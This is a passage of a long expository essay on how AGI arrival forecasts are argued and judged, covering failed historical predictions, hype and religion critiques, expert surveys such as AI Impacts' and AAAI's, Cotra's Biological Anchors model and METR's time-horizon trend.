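AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler problem in the comparison with failed predictions. Short predictions fail first, so the failures should look shorter than the full set even if people's forecasting habits have not changed. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AGI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is no AGI by the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those failures but only a third of all the predictions. If the failures instead look like the full set, as they did in Armstrong and Sotala's graphs, then recent predictions must differ from old ones.

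AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AGI a very similar number of years away. This counts somewhat against the recent predictions, since forecasters who were learning from events should perhaps have changed their estimates. But the six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, also shows that people who volunteered a date in public tended to give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Anyone who judges the field by its public predictions will therefore think it expects AGI sooner than it does.

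Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge best when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters get almost no such feedback. Forecasters can sometimes estimate how long a known job will take, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 whose age suggested to them that a solution was probably not close. They noted that mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh again judged experts overconfident about dates, drawing partly on case studies, and recommended greater uncertainty in every kind of prediction.

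Until AGI arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed will have been wrong, and this will be just as true the day before it arrives. Failed forecasts therefore can't show whether AGI is near, but they are a good reason to distrust narrow date ranges, including a confident statement that AGI is thirty years away.

### The hype argument

A company that says AGI is close can attract investors and recruits and gain access to officials. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made this point in an essay for Noema magazine. According to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the same criticism of people who warn that AGI could be catastrophic, saying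 they have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. On this view, even a frightening forecast advertises the product by making it sound powerful.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed a similar argument at people she knew. Her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" argued that funding, status and the treatment of critics all pushed people towards early dates. Her most serious complaint was that some people who expected AGI soon kept their reasons secret, saying that publishing them might help someone build it. They may be sincere, and even prudent, but outsiders can't check their reasons. Taylor didn't think the people involved had to be lying. In the discussion that followed, she compared the situation to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not its founder believes in it.

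One reader objected that most of the people he knew who gave short forecasts worked at nonprofits, and that companies being wrong about AGI wouldn't make the opposite view true. Another replied that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, since more people want their advice when a technology looks dangerous. Others thought researchers were under pressure to give long forecasts, because those who remembered the AI winters feared that hype would damage the field's funding and reputation. At the time, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most famous members, were saying that AGI was far off. Six years later, one participant wrote that she had been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their motives.

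A speaker's motive affects how strongly a statement counts as evidence. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and then a chief executive announces that it will. She thinks there was a 90% chance he would say so if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, because he is raising money either way. His announcement multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.8, which raises her estimate to about 33%. If she thought the chance of him saying so when it was false was only 30%, her estimate would rise to about 56%. His incentive removes most of the evidence in the announcement, but her estimate still doesn't fall below 30%, as it would if hype were a sign that AGI was distant.

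The size of the discount should also be based on evidence. Company leaders have been somewhat too optimistic about recent progress, but Todd still ranks them among the more accurate groups, so a listener who treats everything they say as sales talk will discount it too much.

### Religion and conspiracy

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". He writes that once readers see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking become obvious. There is a good case for the comparison, because believers expect an enormous event, usually soon. They disagree about what would count as the event, so its failure to arrive never quite refutes them. Insiders are also supposed to see signs that other people miss.

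Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a related argument in a 2024 paper that traced the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Globaia illustrates their argument with Ben Goertzel's 2010 promise of "spacetime engineering" and scientific "future magic", and with a hope that people who upload their minds will live indefinitely. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, borrows the theological term for beliefs about the end of the world. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* adds that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

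Researchers have tested one version of the religious comparison. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, proposed in 2007 that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, an idea sometimes called the "Rapture of the Nerds". If so, predicted dates should cluster around the end of each forecaster's life, and older people should expect AI sooner. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. In the cleaned data, AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait. Some people may still hope that AGI will save them, but that hope doesn't seem to determine the dates they predict.

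The word "conspiracy" fits less well, because conspiracy theories usually explain events by a secret plot, whereas AI companies publicly announce that they intend to build AGI and ask for money to do it. It is fair to criticize the shifting definitions of AGI, and a forecaster can answer by stating what would count as AGI and by when. For example, Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 could be proven wrong, regardless of his beliefs about living forever.

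Religious-sounding beliefs can also come with ordinary causal arguments. The Perry World House essay gives one. Developers at Anthropic already use its model Claude to help write software for new versions of Claude, and if AI could do all of this work without people, which the essay calls "a big if", progress might accelerate enormously. A sceptic can investigate whether AI could do so by looking at which parts of the work still need people. The believers' hopes for the afterlife don't affect the answer, and a religious conviction that no machine can ever think is likewise not evidence that AGI will come late.

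### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". The essay is a rival forecast with its own account of how technology changes the world, though its title sounds dismissive and people sometimes use it that way. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't saying that AI will matter little. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species that will soon escape human control.

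Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects the economy in stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, people start to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. A laboratory can release a new model every few months, but a hospital has to find out whether the model is safe for its patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and change its routines. It can't learn by making a million errors, as a chess program can. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

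Slow adoption is little evidence about when a company will first have a system that meets some definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's companion piece, "AGI Is Not a Milestone", argues that no threshold of ability would set off sudden economic effects. Someone could accept OpenAI's announcement of the AGI era and still agree with that. Opponents argue that sufficiently capable AI would loosen the limits on how fast AI is developed and adopted, by doing AI research and much of the work of putting AI to use. Evidence that organisations are slow to adopt today's AI only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because their opponents are talking about systems that would need less help from the organisation.

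In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor clarified that "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" did not mean predictable or unimportant. In a joint statement that November, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. So even Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer "normal technology" as a reason why AGI can't come soon. They doubt that it will, and they think governments should meanwhile make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse.

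### Complacency

People who give long forecasts also face dismissals that have little to do with their reasons. A common one is that they are complacent and picked a distant date because it lets them carry on as before. This may be true of some of them, but expecting AGI later doesn't have to mean putting off preparations. A person whose median is 2045 may still give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and want precautions now.

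The confusion also works in the other direction. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, one participant pointed to an argument for concentrating on early dates. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so an extra year of work on that case is worth more. Another replied that people should estimate the probabilities first and only then weigh how good or bad each outcome would be. Both points are sound, but the second is easier to forget. A researcher may sensibly spend most of her time preparing for AGI in 2030 while thinking it unlikely, and colleagues who see this may conclude that she expects it.

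### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The charge of complacency is fairer when someone's only argument for a long forecast is that nobody knows when AGI will come. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, in which a person says that a situation is completely uncertain and concludes that it will be fine. He says that for years people had no idea when AGI would come, so they assumed it wasn't coming soon.

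His immediate target was the economist Tyler Cowen, who was writing about AI's dangers rather than when AGI would arrive. Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, and that people who reason at length about AI catastrophe convince themselves that the future is more predictable than it is. He called human extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine.

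Alexander asked readers to suppose that astronomers had seen a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not know what was going to happen, and their uncertainty would not reassure them. Someone could arrive at a 1% risk by listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which involves killing everybody, but that figure would depend entirely on how the list divides up the possibilities.

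The way a forecaster divides up the future can change the probability of AGI arriving within ten years, even without any information about AI. Treating AGI as equally likely to arrive in each decade of the next century gives a 10% chance that it arrives in the first. Treating "within ten years", "later" and "never" as equally likely gives a 33% chance.

Alexander says that someone who knows nothing at all about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but his own rule has trouble with dates too. Someone who gives 50% to AGI by 2030 and also 50% to AGI by 2040 implies that it can't arrive between those years. Ignorance is no more reason to expect an early date than a late one, so the argument that "nobody knows, so it could be next year" doesn't justify expecting AGI next year.

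Cowen is right to be wary of long arguments. He complained of being shown one with nine parts. If each part is 90% likely given the ones before it, there is only a 39% chance that all nine are true. That is a good reason to doubt someone who is certain of the conclusion, but 39% is far too high to call the conclusion a distant possibility.

A long forecast can avoid the fallacy by giving reasons. In the early 1960s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He said that nobody could describe the brain's wiring well enough to copy it, and that computers were bad at recognising patterns. In Muehlhauser's extracts from a 1961 discussion, Shannon suggests that progress might require a different kind of computer, in which groups of components perform each function together and no single component has a simple,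 describable job. Anyone who shared his forecast could watch for a computer of that kind, or for progress in mapping the brain and recognising patterns.

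## Expert surveys as a measure of mainstream opinion

Most of the forecasts in these old disputes about AGI came from people who volunteered them, and volunteers tend to expect AGI about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. Surveys also reach researchers who would never announce a date. They answer anonymously, so they face no consequences for an unusual answer. Once the results are published, the range of private opinion becomes common knowledge. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance within a few years can then point to hundreds of colleagues instead of defending the number alone. A survey can have this effect even if its dates turn out to be badly wrong.

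### From Müller and Bostrom to AI Impacts

By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published the best known in 2014. They questioned four groups, including attendees of an AGI conference and the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and received 170 replies. Together, the respondents put the chance of HLMI at 50% by some point between 2040 and 2050. The survey used HLMI in the looser sense of machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. A sceptic could object that people who attend an AGI conference already believe in AGI.

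Katja Grace and her colleagues largely met that objection in 2016 by inviting everyone they could reach who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied gave a median forecast of 2061 for when machines could do every task. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 researchers, and the median was 2060. In October 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, AI Impacts put mostly identical questions to researchers who had published at six venues. The median among the 2,778 who answered was 2047.

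AI Impacts' surveys became the usual source for claims about what AI researchers think. Grace writes in the organization's *FAQ* that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. TIME (2024) profiled her for the surveys in its list of influential people in AI.

### The survey of December 2024

The latest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in 2026. Its respondents had again published at top AI venues. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but this appears to conflict with the 2,778 people who answered its own survey a year earlier.

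AI Impacts keeps nearly all its questions the same from one survey to the next so that it can compare the answers. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it told respondents that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes and that many questions involved substantial uncertainty, and asked for their "current best guesses". The surveys do collect guesses, since 15 minutes is too short to build a model of AI progress.

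AI Impacts summed up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but one of the forecasts was still much too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054, but that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

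OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while a separate survey, described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that December may or may not have heard of o3. Their answers were not published for well over a year. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues still gave the 2047 median as the result of the most recent large survey, so an official who read their review for current expert opinion was getting guesses from October 2023.

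### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts sends most of its questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, which lets it test several wordings at once. In 2023 it asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour.

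| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The median forecast was 23 years until AI could perform every task and 92 years until it could perform every occupation. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to the questions, so the difference came from the questions rather than from who answered them.

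The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is very odd. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do everything, including AI research, by 2027. But when the survey asked about the respondents' own occupation, AI researcher, the median answer gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do the job by 2043, 80,000 Hours reports.

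In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether respondents really expected people to build AI that outperforms humans at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He noted that Grace and her co-authors were confused too.

Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents in its definitions to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. The survey tried to rule this out too, by telling respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as it does for a juror, though they may have skimmed the instructions.

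The questions also differed in context. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents could allow for wars and bans when answering the others.

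None of this seems enough to explain a 69-year gap. The simplest explanation is that most respondents had no date in mind before taking the survey, and based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind. "Task" may have made them think of the tests on which researchers watch AI improve every few months, while "occupation" may have made them think of a hospital or a courtroom. This is a guess, but it fits another of AI Impacts' results. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year. It gives others a number of years, such as twenty, and asks for the probability. The second version tends to produce later forecasts, although both ask about the same relationship between time and probability.

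The published medians depend on choices analysts make after the survey closes. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst must fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps take judgement. Suppose five people's median years for AGI are 2030, 2035, 2045, 2150 and 2300. The middle one is 2045. But if they put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 85%, 75%, 50%, 10% and 2% respectively, the average is only 44%, and a curve that averages their probabilities will reach 50% some years later.

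### Quoting one number

VentureBeat reported the 2023 results under a headline about a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years. When the study appeared in a journal, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* also led with a single date. The same data would also have supported a headline saying that experts expect some human jobs to be safe until 2116. A reader who saw only one of these headlines would badly misjudge what the surveyed researchers had said, even though each is accurate.

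People on both sides of the argument about timelines use the survey. 80,000 Hours cites it to show that dismissing near-term AGI as science fiction means dismissing a good part of the field. On LessWrong, people have cited it to ask why so many members expected AGI within five years when most researchers did not. The 2023 answers support both uses, since a substantial minority of respondents expected AGI soon and most did not.

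Some findings hold under either wording. The median forecasts are 69 years apart, but the 10% forecasts are only ten years apart, and even under the more cautious wording, researchers as a group gave a 10% chance of full automation within fourteen years. That figure is more useful than the median for deciding whether a short forecast deserves consideration. The direction of change between 2022 and 2023 is also fairly certain, since the median moved earlier by 13 years under one wording and 48 under the other. The comparison is imperfect because AI Impacts had widened its pool from two venues to six.

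### Who replies

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which invited about 20,000 researchers and got responses from 15% of them. One reader objected that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about AI's risks, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently from those who did.

Grace's reply in the FAQ is detailed and mostly convincing. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid participants around $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to it. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The 15% response rate is also ordinary, since an analysis of other surveys suggested about 10% for invitation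 lists this long.

AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of those invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others, so their lower response rate would have made the survey's forecast date too late.

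Her best check, though, tests the risk estimates and not the forecast dates. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the 5% figure wasn't produced by worried researchers.

Suppose half the respondents expect HLMI by 2047, and people with this view were twice as likely to reply as people without it. Then a third of everyone invited holds the view, which is still far more than a fringe. A doubling would be a large effect for an invitation that revealed so little. Changing "task" to "occupation" in the question changes the result much more than any plausible bias in who replied.

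Selection is a bigger problem when people take part because the subject interests them. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about AI progress in 2025 in which half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch describes them, roughly, as junior AI professionals with opinions common in AI safety. But people interested in AGI don't always expect it soon. In a poll of 138 researchers for the 2024 workshop "How Far Are We From AGI", 16.6% said five years or less and 37% said more than twenty.

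### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question is about a method and doesn't mention a date. Imagine a respondent who gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough. If it is enough, she thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2035. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will find the missing idea and build AGI by then. Her overall chance of AGI by 2035 is

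0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

A researcher among the 76% of respondents who doubt that scaling will produce AGI might still have a median forecast of 2035. A colleague among the other 24% might expect scaling to work but have a much longer forecast, because he thinks the chips and power stations will take forty years to build.

People still cite the figure as if it were about when AGI will arrive. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, puts it directly beneath the news that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, as though 475 researchers had agreed with his new date.

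The AAAI result counts against near-term forecasts that assume larger versions of today's models will be enough to reach AGI. How strongly it counts depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to include. By early 2025, companies were also training models to reason through problems and giving them more computing time to answer. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean only larger language models could consider these insufficient and still expect companies to reach AGI with the methods they were already using.

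### Newer surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own, larger survey, with 4,260 usable responses from June and July 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% of respondents agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no time limit, so respondents who agreed could have expected AGI in 2030 or in 2300.

When the researchers said in their own words what most worried them about AI, only 3% named a threat to human existence. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A question that asked for a single worry is weak evidence for this, because a person can think AGI is ten years away and dangerous and still worry most about existing fake news videos.

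AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues give different response rates for the latter's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and put the rate at 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts, defending its own method, puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its own survey.

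The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel more recently, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's median date as 2050. This definition looks easier to meet than HLMI, which covers every task, including physical ones, and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person. Yet the date is three years later than the one published researchers gave in 2023. The later date doesn't show that experts have grown more cautious, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the panel's median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, so people can cite the same panel to argue for or against near-term AGI.

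*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. A researcher could hold this opinion about policy without having any particular date for AGI in mind. But the result makes it harder to claim that only a few campaigners have such worries.

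An anonymous questionnaire measures what researchers think, which may differ from what they will say to another person. Interviews are a little better at measuring what they will say. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two of the participants were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does AI research improves itself faster and faster, though they differed widely on when and how quickly it might happen. Talking to an interviewer is easier than talking to a sceptical head of department, but their openness still suggests far less stigma than in the early 2000s.

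### Are AI researchers the right experts?

All these surveys depend on the assumption that AI researchers are worth asking. Fisher and Severini doubt that confident predictions about AGI rest mainly on technical expertise. They cite Bostrom's argument that, since AGI is still hypothetical, detailed knowledge of today's AI can't tell anyone with certainty what AGI will be like. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to temperament and explained his own worry by saying he was "mildly depressed". Hinton was talking about whether AGI will be dangerous, so his remark is weaker support for their view of whether and when it will arrive.

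The framing effect supports sceptics better than Hinton does. Asking researchers about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moves their median forecast 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. Astronomers give the same date for the next eclipse however the question is worded. If wording changes the researchers' answer this much, they can't be basing the date on what they know about AI. A sceptic who rejects 2047 on these grounds therefore has to reject 2116 too.

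O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. If so, the very wide spread in individual answers reflects real familiarity with the technology, and a median hides the most informative part of the result.

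Grace concedes more of this than her critics tend to notice. She says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and the surveys showed that this was false. Second, governments have to rely on some guess about the future when they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it, so they may as well hear guesses from many well-informed people.

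Her first reason is sound, and it applies equally to short forecasts. A survey can show that an opinion isn't confined to cranks by showing that many informed people hold it, whether or not they are skilled at forecasting. Her second reason holds only if AI researchers guess better than the people who would otherwise be guessing. Economists, historians or professional forecasters might do better or worse, and a survey of only AI researchers can't settle which.

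## Models and measured trends offered as evidence

Survey respondents usually give a date without reasons, whereas a published model derives its date from stated assumptions. A reader who dislikes the result can look for the assumption that is wrong. Dismissing the forecast as too wild is then a weak objection, because anyone can ask the critic which number is too high. But a model can make a forecast easier to discuss without making it more accurate. The best-known model of AGI's arrival, for example, got most of its inputs about right and still gave a date that now looks twenty years too late.

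### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the Biological Anchors report in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, which used such research to choose its grants. The report produced the date near 2050 that Yudkowsky later treated as plainly foolish. Cotra asked how much computation training transformative AI would take, and when someone would be able to afford it. Her estimate required four inputs: the computation needed with 2020 methods, the price of computation, how much developers would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The last three determine how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in how efficiently it is used.

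The computation needed for training was the hardest input to estimate, because nobody had trained such a system. Cotra based her guesses on biology and called them anchors. Scott Alexander counts five in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. The lowest was the computation in one human lifetime of learning, and the highest was the computation in all the animal brains that ever evolved. The other three were estimates of the computation needed to train an AI comparable to a human brain, depending on whether it had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average, and her median forecast was about 2052.

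A simplified version shows how the model works. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which is 12 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀(g).

Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate reaching the requirement would take 22 years. Data that Epoch AI collected for 2020 to 2025 imply 10.7-fold growth, which shortens the time to 12 years. This sketch doesn't reproduce her median, which came from a range of requirements, but it does show that the growth rate matters far more than the nematodes, on which critics spent a good deal of effort. If the anchor is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years.

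Alexander draws on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the actual figure was about 3. She also somewhat underestimated the growth in computation itself. The simplified model treats the two errors separately.

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
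| None | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra had taken her figure for algorithms mainly from one study of image recognition. In that study, a program in 2019 needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. Researchers later found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and image recognition had become an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this warning at the time and argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Because Cotra had published her inputs and said which was weakest, outsiders could find the flaw and later repair it. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to the model,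 the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander finds this encouraging, but anyone who relied on the published probabilities has less reason to, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour. One reason, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out, is that Cotra entered single values for important inputs when she should have entered ranges.

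### Did social pressure choose the date?

Alexander concluded that one bad estimate can ruin a whole project. A commenter on his post suggested that social pressure had more or less determined Cotra's answer in advance. In the commenter's view, if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deceit.

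As evidence, the commenter cited Cotra's later revision of her forecast. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and wrote that the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and less from events. The commenter admitted that Cotra made this change before ChatGPT came out, and that opinion shifted most when it did.

Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe the theory less. He said that Cotra had little room to choose a different number because the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind, and that nearly everything else in the model was about right. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable person in 2020 could have forecast an earlier date without simply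 raising that rate.

Alexander slightly overstated his case, because Cotra's report also mentions a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which Cotra chose not to examine closely. That study pointed to similar or slower progress, so using it would not have reduced the error. A better test is how much of the error came from Cotra's own judgement. The image study implies that algorithms improve about 1.7-fold a year, and she lowered this to about 1.3 because she expected slower progress on transformative AI. With the study's figure unchanged, the simplified model would have given 18 years instead of 22. Her adjustment explains less than four of the ten years by which that model was wrong, so the evidence on this one input favours Alexander.

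Cotra's report can't settle the larger question, because the commenter's claim is about what she would have done if the study had reported a faster rate. A modeller who thought 1.3 was sensible would write the same report as one who stopped adjusting when the date felt respectable. The commenter called the theory "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". A record of when Cotra chose each number, and whether she had already seen the date it produced, would help.

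Forecasters occasionally report this kind of influence. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a history of his own medians in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates. By mid-2024 it was 2035, and he attributes the last three years of that shift at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. They may have had good arguments, but the people around him affected his forecast in both periods, and readers could not have known this from the forecast alone.

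Another critic complained on LessWrong that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report with graphs and get a conclusion that doesn't shock it. Length does impress people, but in this case the pages about anchors did not support the number that turned out to matter.

### METR's time horizon

A simpler approach is to measure what AI can do and draw a line through the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known example. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, an AI with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

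In February 2026 Alexander wrote that the best AIs were about to be able to complete tasks that take a day of work. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert 2026) reports that by May, METR's estimates had the length of task AIs could complete, or time horizon, doubling every three months. Other forecasters were using doubling times of four or five months. Starting from eight hours in February, these rates would put the horizon between 32 and 81 hours of work by December, so any single figure goes out of date quickly.

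In a reply to Schubert, Yarrow Bouchard summarised two harsh critiques of METR's graph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, examined how METR made the graph and called it "misguided" to predict future AI from it. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University's business school, found "far too many compounding errors to excuse" and accused METR of describing the graph misleadingly on Twitter. He said the graph should not change a reader's mind at all.

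Another reader answered that other organisations had found a doubling time of about four months using very different tasks. Bouchard replied that one of these groups had copied METR's method, so it might have copied its faults, and that another had tested only tasks whose prompts contained all the necessary information. The reader pointed out that the replication had at least used new tasks and timed different people on them. That addresses the worry that METR picked an odd set of tasks or unusually slow workers, but not the worry that tidy tasks are a poor guide to real jobs, which Schubert says some of METR's own researchers consider important.

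How much an error matters also depends on its type. Suppose METR overstated every human time by a factor of three. The true horizon would be a third of the published one, and AI would reach any given length 1.6 doublings later, or about six months at a four-month doubling time. That delay would hardly affect a forecast. But if METR overstated the times for the longest tasks much more than for the short ones, the slope would be wrong, and so would every date read off the line. Witkin's zero is hard to accept when separate sets of tasks give similar slopes. Still, nobody has shown how long a horizon would amount to AGI, so the graph alone can't supply a date.

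### Schubert and the burden of proof

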